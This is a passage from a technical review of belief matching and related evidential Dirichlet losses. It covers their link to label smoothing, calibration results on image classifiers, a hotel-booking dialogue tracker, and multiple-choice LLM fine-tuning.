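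To train the network, one needs a measure of how far its distribution $q = \text{Dir}(\alpha(x))$ is from the posterior. Joo and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It appears in an identity that holds for any $q$:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log z_y] - \text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, \text{Dir}(\beta)\bigr)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x, y)\bigr)$$

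The left side, called the evidence, is the log probability of the label under the prior alone, so it doesn't depend on the network. The last term cannot be negative, so the other two together are a lower bound on the evidence. Raising the bound shrinks the last term by the same amount, which moves the network's distribution towards the posterior.

Both parts of the bound have exact formulas, so training needs no random sampling. The first is

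$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log z_y] = \psi(\alpha_y) - \psi(\alpha_0)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log \Gamma$. For large arguments $\psi(a)$ is close to $\log a$, so this term is close to $\log(\alpha_y / \alpha_0)$, the log of the predicted probability. Its negative is then nearly the ordinary log loss, plus a small charge for being spread out. With a mean of 0.7 for the correct class, the log loss is 0.357. The digamma version is 0.359 at a concentration of 100 and 0.416 at a concentration of 4.

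By itself this term would drive $\alpha_y$ to infinity. The KL term pulls the distribution back towards the prior, and with a flat prior it is

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1)\bigr) = \log \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(K) \prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k - 1)\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0)\bigr)$$

These functions add very little computation to a training step.

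One can derive the same loss without variational inference, the technique behind the lower bound. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) shows that belief matching shares its objective with several methods that have quite different justifications. All of them belong to evidential deep learning, a family of methods that train a network to output a Dirichlet distribution and treat its concentration as evidence. Some of these methods choose a sharp Dirichlet target for each label and minimize the KL divergence to it directly. The method that gave the family its name uses squared error in place of the digamma term.

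### Making one label count for more

Taken literally, the Bayesian target gives far too little probability to the observed label. With $K$ classes, a flat prior and one label, the posterior mean for the labelled class is $2/(K+1)$. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox et al., 2022) points out that with 100 classes this is 2/101, so a network that matched the target would be about 2% confident in the labels it was trained on.

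One remedy is a weaker prior. With four classes and $\beta = 0.01$ for each, the posterior after one label is Dir(1.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with a mean of 0.97 for the labeled class. But Dirichlet parameters near zero make training difficult. The gradient of the digamma term with respect to the correct class's logit is roughly $-1/\alpha_y$ when $\alpha_y$ is small. If that logit is −5, the gradient is about −148, whereas the gradient of the ordinary log loss never exceeds 1 in size. A weak prior pushes most of the Dirichlet parameters into this region, so the update is very large whenever the network has wrongly given the correct class a parameter near zero. Kapoor and colleagues used such a prior for Bayesian neural networks, and replaced the Dirichlet with a Gaussian approximation because it was much more stable numerically.

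Joo and colleagues keep the prior flat, with $\beta = 1$ for every class, and multiply the KL term by a small constant $\lambda$. The loss for one training example becomes

$$\ell(x, y) = -\bigl[\psi(\alpha_y) - \psi(\alpha_0)\bigr] + \lambda\, \text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\alpha) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1)\bigr)$$

To find its minimum, one can collect the terms into a single divergence:

$$\ell(x, y) = \lambda\, \text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\alpha) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1 + e_y/\lambda)\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

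Here $e_y$ is the one-hot vector, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. For an input seen once, the loss is therefore lowest at $\alpha = 1 + e_y/\lambda$. With four classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the target is Dir(101, 1, 1, 1). The mean probability of the labelled class is 101/104, or about 0.97, the same as with the weak prior, but no parameter has to go below 1. The target logits are $\log 101$, or about 4.6, for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

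Multiplying the KL term by 0.01 has the same effect as counting each label a hundred times. Critics of a similar adjustment in Bayesian neural networks argue that it departs from Bayes' rule. Kapoor and colleagues reply that it expresses a reasonable belief about the data, since labels in standard image datasets contain very little noise and a classifier should be confident in them. This defence is weaker for text, because the token that follows "She opened the" is one of many that could have followed, so it is not a nearly noise-free label for that context.

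The flat prior does not entirely remove the gradient problem, because a network's logits can still be strongly negative early in training. Joo and colleagues had trouble training deep networks such as ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, because the gradients exploded at the start. They solved this by gradually raising the learning rate from a low initial value and scaling down any gradient whose norm exceeded 1.

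### What happens with a large vocabulary

The right $\lambda$ depends heavily on the number of classes. For an input seen once, the target mean for the labelled class is

$$m_y = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

The flat prior adds one imaginary label for every class, so its weight grows with $K$, while the real label still counts $1/\lambda$ times. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and $\lambda = 0.01$, the observed token has a target probability of 101/50,100, or about 0.002, and the other tokens share the remaining 99.8%. A language model that matched this target would write almost random text. The table gives the target at $\lambda = 0.01$ for different numbers of classes, and the $\lambda$ needed for a target of 0.95.

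| Classes | Example | Target at $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda$ for a target of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Multiple-choice question | 0.97 | 0.018 |
| 10 | CIFAR-10 images | 0.92 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | CIFAR-100 images | 0.505 | 0.00053 |
| 1,000 | ImageNet images | 0.092 | 0.000053 |
| 50,000 | Vocabulary of moderate size | 0.0020 | 0.0000011 |
| 128,256 | Llama 3 vocabulary | 0.0008 | 0.0000004 |

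For a typical vocabulary, $\lambda$ has to be about one in a million. The settings that *probly* (2026) reports for the squared-error version of evidential deep learning show a similar dependence on the number of classes. The final weight on the KL term was 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) argues against fixing the prior's weight to the number of classes and makes it an adjustable setting instead.

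Even a well-chosen $\lambda$ still causes a problem in generated text. A target of 0.95 spreads the other 5% equally over the rest of the vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in the context. If a model learned this target perfectly, about one in twenty tokens sampled at a temperature of 1 would be a random entry from the vocabulary. That would ruin a paragraph, but it would hardly affect a multiple-choice answer, which depends only on the relative probabilities of A, B, C and D.

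A prior centred on plausible tokens would avoid this. The prior need not be flat, since the optimum for any prior $\text{Dir}(\beta)$ is $\beta + e_y/\lambda$. But someone would have to supply a sensible $\beta$ for each context, which is close to the problem the language model is meant to solve. Applying the loss to a short list of options also avoids the difficulty. *Knowing What You Know* (2020) did this for a dialogue system, in the first use of belief matching on language.

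### The link to label smoothing

If $\varepsilon$ is the smoothing weight, label smoothing gives the labelled class a target of $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$. The mean of the belief matching target has exactly this form. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction for $m_y$ by $\lambda$ gives

$$m_y = \frac{1 + \lambda}{1 + K\lambda} = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{K\lambda}{1 + K\lambda}$$

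With $\lambda = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.038 for four classes and 0.998 for 50,000, which explains the absurd targets. The smoothing of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues applied to Llama 3 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.0000009. Label smoothing sets $\varepsilon$ directly, so its strength does not change with the size of the vocabulary.

Huang and colleagues also derive label smoothing from a Dirichlet prior, but they use the most probable list under the posterior instead of the average one. Under a flat prior, the most probable list after one label is the one-hot list, so the prior has no effect and training is unchanged. To get smoothing, they raise each prior parameter slightly above 1, to $1 + b/K$. The most probable list then gives the labelled class a probability of $(1 + b/K)/(1 + b)$, which is label smoothing with $\varepsilon = b/(1+b)$. The extra weight $b$ is a total for the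 whole vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

The exact posterior takes account of how many labels an input has, which is why Joo and colleagues prefer it to label smoothing. But the loss they train with does not keep this advantage. It charges the KL term once for every training example, so an input with $n$ labels pays it $n$ times, and the optimum is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{c_k}{n\lambda}$$

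Only the proportions $c_k/n$ matter. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the photograph has a target of Dir(71, 21, 11, 1) whether ten people labelled it or a hundred. This agrees with the exact posterior for a hundred labels and is much too sharp for ten. Shen and colleagues prove the general result. With unlimited data, the optimum for an input whose true class probabilities are $\eta$ is $\text{Dir}(\beta + \eta/\lambda)$, and with a flat prior its mean is

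$$m_k = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\eta_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Label smoothing has the same optimum as belief matching, so the two methods have the same target probabilities for every input, not only for inputs seen once. Any difference in calibration between them must come from how a real network falls short of that optimum.

Unlike label smoothing, belief matching trains the network to produce a full Dirichlet, which gives a concentration as well as a mean in one pass, without sampling. The loss also fixes the overall level of the logits, which label smoothing leaves free, and penalizes errors differently away from the optimum. But the optimal concentration is $K + 1/\lambda$ for every training input, so it need not reflect how much evidence the network had.

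The formula for the mean also shows that belief matching would be miscalibrated even if it worked perfectly. With 10 classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, a class whose true probability is 0.9 gets a mean of 0.83. The log loss has no such bias because it is a proper scoring rule. Belief matching can still improve calibration in practice, because large classifiers trained with log loss are overconfident on new inputs, and pulling their probabilities towards uniform offsets this. The correction has to match the amount of overconfidence, so users have to tune $\lambda$, and each value requires another training run.

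### Results on images

Joo and colleagues tested belief matching mainly on image classifiers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet-50 on two collections of small photographs. It also includes an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with log loss | 3.82% | 13.48% |
| Belief matching | 1.66% | 4.25% |
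| Ensemble of five networks | 1.04% | 3.54% |

Belief matching reduced calibration error by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by about two thirds on CIFAR-100. The ensemble was somewhat better calibrated on both, but it takes five times as much computation to train and to run. For most uses, the single network would be the better choice.

Joo and colleagues found that belief matching, besides improving calibration, consistently made their networks more accurate on new examples. The evidence is weakest for ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, because they trained each network on it only once. A single run doesn't show how much the error rate would vary with a different random start, so a small difference on ImageNet means little.

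Later tests suggest that the exact form of the loss matters less than its derivation implies. Shen and colleagues compared belief matching with other evidential methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measuring how well each method's uncertainty identified misclassified images and images from unfamiliar datasets. Belief matching did about as well as the squared-error version. On CIFAR-10, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 always helped the networks detect unfamiliar images. These tests measured AUROC, not calibration error, and the best $\lambda$ can differ between the two. A very small $\lambda$ moves the target mean back towards one-hot, which removes the correction that helps calibration.

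### The missing comparison with temperature scaling

The 2020 experiments do not compare belief matching with temperature scaling, the obvious alternative because it needs no retraining. Indirect comparisons give conflicting results.

*Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (Joo and Chung, 2020) is a follow-up by two of the three inventors of belief matching. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary loss and got an ECE of 13.95%, close to the 13.48% of the earlier experiment. Temperature scaling reduced it to 8.41%. If that figure is typical of temperature scaling, belief matching does clearly better, with an ECE of 4.25%.

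Guo and colleagues had much better results with temperature scaling. For five networks on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE from between 4.9% and 16.5% to between 1.0% and 2.3%, according to their figures as reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). By these figures, temperature scaling beats both belief matching and the five-network ensemble. Both teams chose the temperature by log loss on held-out examples, so the fitting method does not explain the gap between their results. The networks and training recipes differed, so only a test on the same trained networks could settle which method is better.

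Joo and Chung give a reason to prefer a correction made during training. Temperature scaling depends on the quality of the held-out examples, and those examples can't be used to train the network. Having less training data matters most when labelled data are scarce. Belief matching only partly avoids this problem, because choosing $\lambda$ sensibly also requires held-out data.

The follow-up also tested simpler penalties that discourage large logits. On CIFAR-100, adding the average squared size of the logits to the loss lowered ResNet-50's ECE to 5.5%, and the best of the four penalties lowered it to 4.7%. That is nearly as good as belief matching in a very similar experiment, and the penalties don't need a Dirichlet distribution. On CIFAR-10, the best penalty reached 2.1%, against 1.7% for belief matching. Joo and Chung did not include belief matching in their comparison, so these figures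 come from separate runs. Still, much of belief matching's benefit on images seems to come from keeping the logits small, which its KL term does.

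## Belief matching in a dialogue system

The most direct evidence on how belief matching works with language comes from an assistant that helps people book hotels, restaurants and trains. After each message from the user, the assistant updates a set of slots, such as a restaurant's area, price range and cuisine, each with a fixed list of possible values. A state tracker commits to one value per slot, while a belief tracker gives every value a probability, and these probabilities make up the belief state. The term "belief state" is older than belief matching and unrelated to it. It refers to probabilities about what the user wants, whereas the belief in belief matching is a distribution over possible lists of probabilities.

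The assistant can use the probabilities to decide what to do next. If the tracker gives "east" a probability of 0.55 and "centre" 0.40, the assistant can ask about the area again to avoid booking a hotel in the wrong part of town.

### The 2020 experiment

*Knowing What You Know* compared several training losses and corrections on MultiWOZ 2.1, a standard collection of written booking conversations. It used an existing tracker called SUMBT. BERT encodes each turn of the conversation, an attention layer selects the information relevant to a given slot, and a recurrent network carries information over from earlier turns. SUMBT then scores each candidate value by the Euclidean distance between the resulting vector and a similar vector for that value.

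Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns in which the tracker's top value is right for every slot. This is demanding, since a tracker that got each of 30 slots right 98% of the time, independently, would get all 30 right in only 55% of turns. A more lenient version counts a slot with at least five candidates as right if the true value is among the top three.

The joint goal calibration error adapts the expected calibration error (ECE) to whole turns. It compares joint goal accuracy with the tracker's confidence in its least certain slot:

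$$\text{conf} = \min_{s \,\in\, \text{slots}} \; \max_{v \,\in\, \text{values}} \; \hat{p}(v \mid s)$$

The values of $\lambda$ for belief matching (0.003) and the smoothing coefficient (0.05) were chosen by a search on validation data. Each dropout ensemble in the table averages 35 runs of one network, with random units switched off in each run. The last row is for an ensemble that averages ten separate networks, each trained on a random sample of 7,500 dialogues.

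| Method | Joint goal accuracy | Top-three accuracy | Joint goal calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy (ordinary log loss) | 46.78% | 69.97% | 1.996 |
| Label smoothing | 46.32% | 74.57% | 1.292 |
| Belief matching | 31.03% | 45.16% | 4.922 |
| Cross entropy, temperature scaling | 46.78% | 69.97% | 4.758 |
| Cross entropy, dropout ensemble | 47.18% | 71.14% | 2.909 |
| Label smoothing, dropout ensemble | 46.36% | 76.12% | 2.217 |
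| Label smoothing, ten networks | 48.41% | 84.08% | 0.841 |

Belief matching did worst on all three measures. Even with three guesses per slot, it was less accurate than cross entropy with one guess, so the tracker had learned the task badly and wasn't just ranking the correct value slightly too low.

Temperature scaling more than doubled the error of cross entropy. *Knowing What You Know* attributes this to applying the same correction to every prediction. A single temperature is especially awkward here because the slots differ greatly in how many values they have. Suppose the top value has a probability of 0.95 and the others share the rest equally. The fitted temperature of 1.73 lowers that probability to 0.75 in a slot with five values, but to 0.33 in a slot with 290.

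### Problems with the error measure

The probability that every slot is right can't be higher than the probability that the least certain one is right, and it is usually much lower. If each of 30 independent slots has a calibrated confidence of 0.98, the joint confidence is 0.98 and the joint accuracy is 0.55. The measured gap would be 0.43, even though the tracker has no calibration error on any slot. The measure therefore favours methods that make the individual slots underconfident, as label smoothing can.

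The reported errors are also on the wrong scale. ECE is a weighted average of gaps that each lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1, yet all but one of the errors do. The code that van Niekerk released as *Neural Belief Tracking* divides by the number of dialogues instead of the number of turns, and it counts the blank turns that pad short dialogues to a fixed length.

The sizes of the 2020 calibration errors are unreliable, so joint goal accuracy is the clearer sign that something went wrong with belief matching. A follow-up by van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021), *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking*, gives errors of 25.46% for the cross-entropy tracker and 10.73% for the ten-network ensemble. The 2020 figures for both are about 7.84 times as large. Dividing the other 2020 errors by 7.84 would give 16% for label smoothing, 63% for belief matching and 61% for temperature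 scaling. The figure for temperature scaling is hardly possible, because a tracker that is right in 46.78% of turns can have an error of at most 53% unless it tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

### Was the prior to blame?

*Knowing What You Know* suggests that the right prior is difficult to choose. This is plausible for calibration, because the flat prior adds one imaginary label per value and some slots have far more values than others. In the released code, a yes-or-no slot has four values, including "none" and "do not care". A time slot has 290, one for every five minutes of the day plus the same two. With $\lambda = 0.003$, the target probability for the correct value is about 0.99 in the yes-or-no slot and 0.54 in the time slot.

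A tracker that matched these targets would never be more than about 0.54 confident in a time slot, even when the user had not mentioned a time and the correct value was "none". Since joint confidence is the minimum over slots, it could not exceed about 0.54 in any turn. Label smoothing with a total weight of 0.05 gives the correct value a target of about 0.95 in slots of any size.

The prior does not explain the loss of accuracy. In the target distribution, the correct value has a parameter of 334 and every other value has a parameter of 1, so the correct value still ranks first by a wide margin. Label smoothing also pulls probabilities towards uniform, and it reduced accuracy by only half a point.

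The released code casts more doubt on this explanation, because its loss differs from the one in the paper. It replaces the KL divergence between two Dirichlet distributions with a divergence between their means. At high concentrations this amounts to label smoothing with a weight of about 0.003, and the target for the correct value is 0.997 whatever the size of the slot. If this code produced the published results, the flat prior had almost no influence on them, but the results in the table may have come from a different version.

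Another possible cause is the way the tracker scores values. In belief matching, the scores have to determine the sizes of the Dirichlet parameters as well as their proportions. If the score is minus the distance, so that closer values are more probable, every score is zero or negative. The exponential then turns it into a parameter of at most 1, far below the target of 334. The released code instead uses $1/(1-x)$ for a negative score $x$, which is also at most 1 but falls much more slowly with distance. A value at distance 50 would still have a parameter of 0.02. With 289 such values in a time slot, a correct value at distance zero would have a mean probability of only 0.15. A softmax on the same scores would give it almost 1.

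This would be a serious handicap, but whether it exists depends on the sign of the score, and *Knowing What You Know* reports no experiment that tests it. Training with the same loss and an ordinary output layer, whose logits can be large and positive, would show whether the distances were the cause.

The experiment shows that belief matching can fail badly when added to an existing tracker, but it covers only one architecture and one dataset, with a single number per method. The results don't show whether the failure came from a weakness of the loss, a poor fit with distance scores or a problem in the code. They also give little evidence of how belief matching would do on other language tasks.

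### Distilling an ensemble into a Dirichlet

The ten-network ensemble had the best results in 2020, but it is slow to run. The follow-up improved the tracker, built a new ensemble of ten and trained a single network to imitate it, a method called distillation. In ordinary distillation, the single network learns the ensemble's average probabilities, which loses information about how much the members disagree. Ensemble distribution distillation keeps this information by training the network to output a Dirichlet distribution, with a higher concentration where the members agree.

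Its loss has the same form as belief matching. If $\hat{\pi}_k$ is the ensemble's average probability for value $k$, the loss for one example is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{\pi}_k \bigl[\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0)\bigr] + \frac{1}{\beta_0}\, \text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\alpha) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1)\bigr)$$

The ensemble's average replaces the label, and $1/\beta_0$ replaces $\lambda$. The important difference is that $\beta_0$ varies from one example to the next. It comes from the spread of the $M$ members' probabilities $\pi_k^{(m)}$:

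$$\beta_0 = K + \frac{K-1}{2D}, \qquad D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{\pi}_k \Bigl(\log \hat{\pi}_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_k^{(m)}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a slot has two values and the ensemble has two members. If the members give the first value probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, $\beta_0$ is about 16. If they give it 0.82 and 0.78, the average is still 0.8 but $\beta_0$ is about 400. The optimal parameters are $1 + \beta_0 \hat{\pi}_k$, so the concentration rises with agreement. In belief matching, the optimal concentration is the same for every training input. Here it reflects how closely the ensemble agrees on each input, but this requires training ten networks first.

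The follow-up reports these results on MultiWOZ 2.1. Its accuracy for the 2020 ensemble is slightly higher than the 48.41% first published.

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 tracker, cross entropy | 46.78% | 25.46% |
| 2020 tracker, ten-network ensemble | 48.71% | 10.73% |
| New tracker, single network | 51.11% | 15.13% |
| New tracker, ten-network ensemble | 52.04% | 6.84% |
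| New tracker, ordinary distillation | 52.26% | 7.54% |
| New tracker, Dirichlet distillation | 51.22% | 7.09% |

Both distilled networks kept nearly all of the ensemble's calibration. A single network processes a turn in about 78 milliseconds, compared with 768 for the ensemble. Since ordinary distillation did almost as well as the Dirichlet version, most of the improvement seems to come from learning from an ensemble. Calibration error also varies between versions of the tracker. *SetSUMBT-dst-nlu-multiwoz21* on Hugging Face, a later Dirichlet tracker distilled from five networks, has a joint goal calibration error of 12.7%.

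These results make it unlikely that a Dirichlet loss is inherently unsuited to this task. They don't show what went wrong in 2020, because the new tracker also has a different encoder, uses cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, and learns from an ensemble's probabilities instead of single labels.

### Does the assistant do better?

The state trackers of 2020 reached an accuracy of up to 56%, well above that of any belief tracker. *Knowing What You Know* argues that belief trackers make up for this with better probabilities, because the ensemble's predictions had an average Euclidean distance of 1.10 from the true labels, while a state tracker's must average at least 1.24. That minimum appears to be twice what it should be. One wrong slot at full confidence gives a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, and if this happened in 44% of turns, the average would be 0.62.

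Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the value of the probabilities more directly, by giving them to a dialogue policy, the part of the assistant that decides what to do next. Every policy received the most likely value for each slot. Some also received its probability, and some an additional measure of uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the slot's probabilities, which any softmax provides. Knowledge uncertainty requires the Dirichlet:

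$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[\pi]\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{H}[\pi]\bigr]}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}}$$

Here $\pi$ is a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. If every list splits evenly between "east" and "centre", the knowledge uncertainty is zero, because the lists are identical and all of the uncertainty comes from the message's ambiguity. If half the lists assign probability 1 to "east" and half assign it to "centre", the average is the same even split, but all of the uncertainty is knowledge uncertainty.

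Van Niekerk and colleagues trained the policies by reinforcement learning with a simulated user that varied the wording in 20% of actions, for example by asking for somewhere "upscale" instead of "expensive". They trained five policies for each setting and tested each on 1,000 dialogues. They then recruited 380 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to try six of the systems, with about 550 dialogues per system. The table gives the share of dialogues that succeeded, as judged by the participants in the human trial.

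| Tracker | Uncertainty given to the policy | Simulated users | Human users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | None | 78.67% | 48.99% |
| Single network | Confidence | 83.25% | 67.05% |
| Ordinary distillation | None | 82.25% | 64.09% |
| Ordinary distillation | Confidence | 83.75% | not tested |
| Ordinary distillation | Confidence and total | 86.83% | 68.25% |
| Dirichlet distillation | None | 83.75% | 66.25% |
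| Dirichlet distillation | Confidence | 84.08% | not tested |
| Dirichlet distillation | Confidence and total | 84.83% | not tested |
| Dirichlet distillation | Confidence and knowledge | 85.17% | 71.61% |

Giving the policy the tracker's uncertainty helped with every tracker. The largest gain, 18 points with human users, came from the ordinary softmax confidence of a single network trained with label smoothing. The tracker's accuracy was the same with and without this information, so the improvement came entirely from how the policy used it. In one conversation, a user asked for a hotel that was "eastern", and the assistant asked about the area again until the user said "the east".

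The evidence for the Dirichlet is weaker. With simulated users, adding knowledge uncertainty to confidence gained only 1.1 points, and the best system used total uncertainty from an ordinary softmax. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest that the simulator's messages contain little real ambiguity, which would make total uncertainty more informative there. With human users, the Dirichlet system came first, and they report its lead as statistically significant. But it beat the other distilled system by only 3.4 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points if the dialogues are independent. The human trial also didn't test a Dirichlet system that used confidence alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from knowledge uncertainty.

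### No test on free text

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used belief matching to train a model to write free text. The 2020 tracker chose from lists of at most a few hundred values, whereas a language model chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The only direct evidence about belief matching on language is therefore one poor result on a classification task, and what is known about Dirichlet outputs in large language models comes from related methods.

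## Dirichlet outputs in large language models and what their concentration measures

Researchers have applied several methods related to belief matching to large language models, nearly always on multiple-choice questions. They interpret the mean of a Dirichlet distribution as the confidence in each option and its concentration as the amount of evidence behind it. The means are often better calibrated than ordinary softmax probabilities, but the concentration is much less reliable because the usual losses don't train it to reflect the amount of evidence.

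### The original evidential loss

Evidential deep learning takes its name from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, a 2018 paper by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir. Their network outputs evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ classes, and the Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. The distribution is flat when there is no evidence for any class. Later versions usually compute the evidence with the softplus function, $\log(1 + e^u)$, which turns any logit $u$ into a positive number.

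The vacuity, $K/\alpha_0$, is the share of the concentration that does not come from evidence. If a four-option question has 4 units of evidence for A and none for the others, the parameters are (5, 1, 1, 1), the mean probability of A is 0.625 and the vacuity is 0.5. With 16 units, the mean rises to 0.85 and the vacuity falls to 0.2.

If $y$ is the one-hot label and $m_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$ is the mean, the loss for one example is

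$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ (y_k - m_k)^2 + \frac{m_k(1 - m_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1} \right] + \lambda\, \text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1)\bigr)$$

The sum is the average squared distance between the label and a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. In the KL term, $\tilde\alpha$ is a copy of $\alpha$ with the correct class's parameter reset to 1, so the term penalizes only evidence for wrong classes.

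| | Original evidential loss | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet parameters | $\text{softplus}(f_k) + 1$ | $e^{f_k}$ |
| Data term | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
| KL penalty applies to | Wrong classes | All classes |
| Best parameter for the correct class, given one label | No finite value | $1 + 1/\lambda$ |

The original loss is about 0.0017 with parameters (101, 1, 1, 1) and about 0.00002 with (1001, 1, 1, 1), so training keeps raising the evidence for the correct class. Belief matching with $\lambda = 0.01$ stops raising the correct class's parameter at 101.

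### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

This lack of a limit can make evidential models overconfident. *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called IB-EDL, which adds an information bottleneck. The bottleneck is a penalty on evidence that carries information about the input that does not help predict the label. For each option, the language model outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of one logit. Training adds random noise with that standard deviation to the mean, and the softplus then turns the result into evidence. The penalty includes the squared size of the means, which discourages very large evidence. IB-EDL adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model.

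Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on six datasets. Four contain science questions: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA (OBQA) and SciQ. The other two are CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and RACE, which tests reading comprehension. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent. Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and then approximates the uncertainty in the fine-tuned weights with a Gaussian. R-EDL replaces the 1 in $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ with an adjustable number.

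| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OBQA | CSQA | SciQ | RACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 19.7 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 18.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Original evidential loss | 6.5 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| VID | 11.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| R-EDL | 10.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
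| IB-EDL | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

IB-EDL had the lowest error on four of the six datasets and beat softmax on all six, with similar or better accuracy. On ARC-Challenge it also reduced the log loss from 2.25 to 0.69. An ensemble barely improved on softmax except on ARC-Easy.

The original evidential loss nearly doubled the calibration error on SciQ, to 11.1 points. Accuracy was 93.1%, so overconfidence can account for at most 6.9 of those points, and at least 4.2 must come from underconfidence. A method that reduces confidence can reduce it too far on an easy dataset.

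VID is probably the closest of these methods to belief matching. Its name fits a variational Dirichlet method from 2018 whose loss, like that of belief matching, combines an expected log loss with a KL penalty on all classes. VID reduced the ECE by 42% to 55% on every dataset, a much better result than belief matching had in the 2020 dialogue system.

The comparison does not include temperature scaling, the remedy for an overconfident softmax that needs the least compute. Like temperature scaling, IB-EDL needs tuning. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026), which uses IB-EDL as a baseline, searches for a separate bottleneck weight for each model and dataset. Evidential training may still offer some benefit that temperature scaling cannot, because temperature scaling does not change accuracy. When Li and colleagues randomly changed 30% of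 the training labels, Llama 2 7B reached 51% accuracy on ARC-Challenge with ordinary fine-tuning and 57% with the original evidential loss.

All these results rely on reducing the vocabulary to a few letters. The methods take the logits of the tokens A to D (or E) at the position where the answer begins, and ignore the rest of Llama 3's 128,256 logits. The original parameterization would be awkward for a full vocabulary because every parameter is at least 1. Wang (2026), in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, shows that a highest mean of $p_{\max}$ then requires

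$$\alpha_0 \ge \frac{K - 1}{1 - p_{\max}}$$

The concentration must be at least 60 for 95% confidence in one of four options, and at least 2.6 million for the same confidence in one of 128,256 tokens. A high concentration may therefore just mean that the model is confident, regardless of how much evidence it has.

### Adding a Dirichlet to a finished model

Fine-tuning a large model with a new loss takes a lot of compute and can make the model less accurate. The Dirichlet meta-model, a method from 2022, leaves the original model unchanged. A second network reads the hidden representations from all the original model's layers and outputs a Dirichlet distribution. The second network grows with the depth and width of the original, so it is unwieldy for large models.

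Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, use a smaller add-on, known as ETN, that reads only the last hidden state. It rescales the model's logits $z_k$ by a positive number $A$:

$$\alpha_k = \text{softplus}(A z_k) + b$$

The add-on predicts a gamma distribution for $A$, and the final probabilities are an average over 20 draws. All options share the same $A$ and $b$, so their order does not change. ETN works much like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each question, but it also produces a concentration. Chun and colleagues avoid the exponential that belief matching uses because a pretrained model's logits can be large, and a logit of 25 would give a Dirichlet parameter of 72 billion.

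One of their baselines is very close to belief matching. It fine-tunes the language model by minimizing the KL divergence from the model's Dirichlet to a target with parameter $\nu$ for the correct option and 1 for the others. This is the belief matching loss with $\lambda = 1/(\nu - 1)$, up to a constant factor. The differences are the softplus and a trainable $b$.

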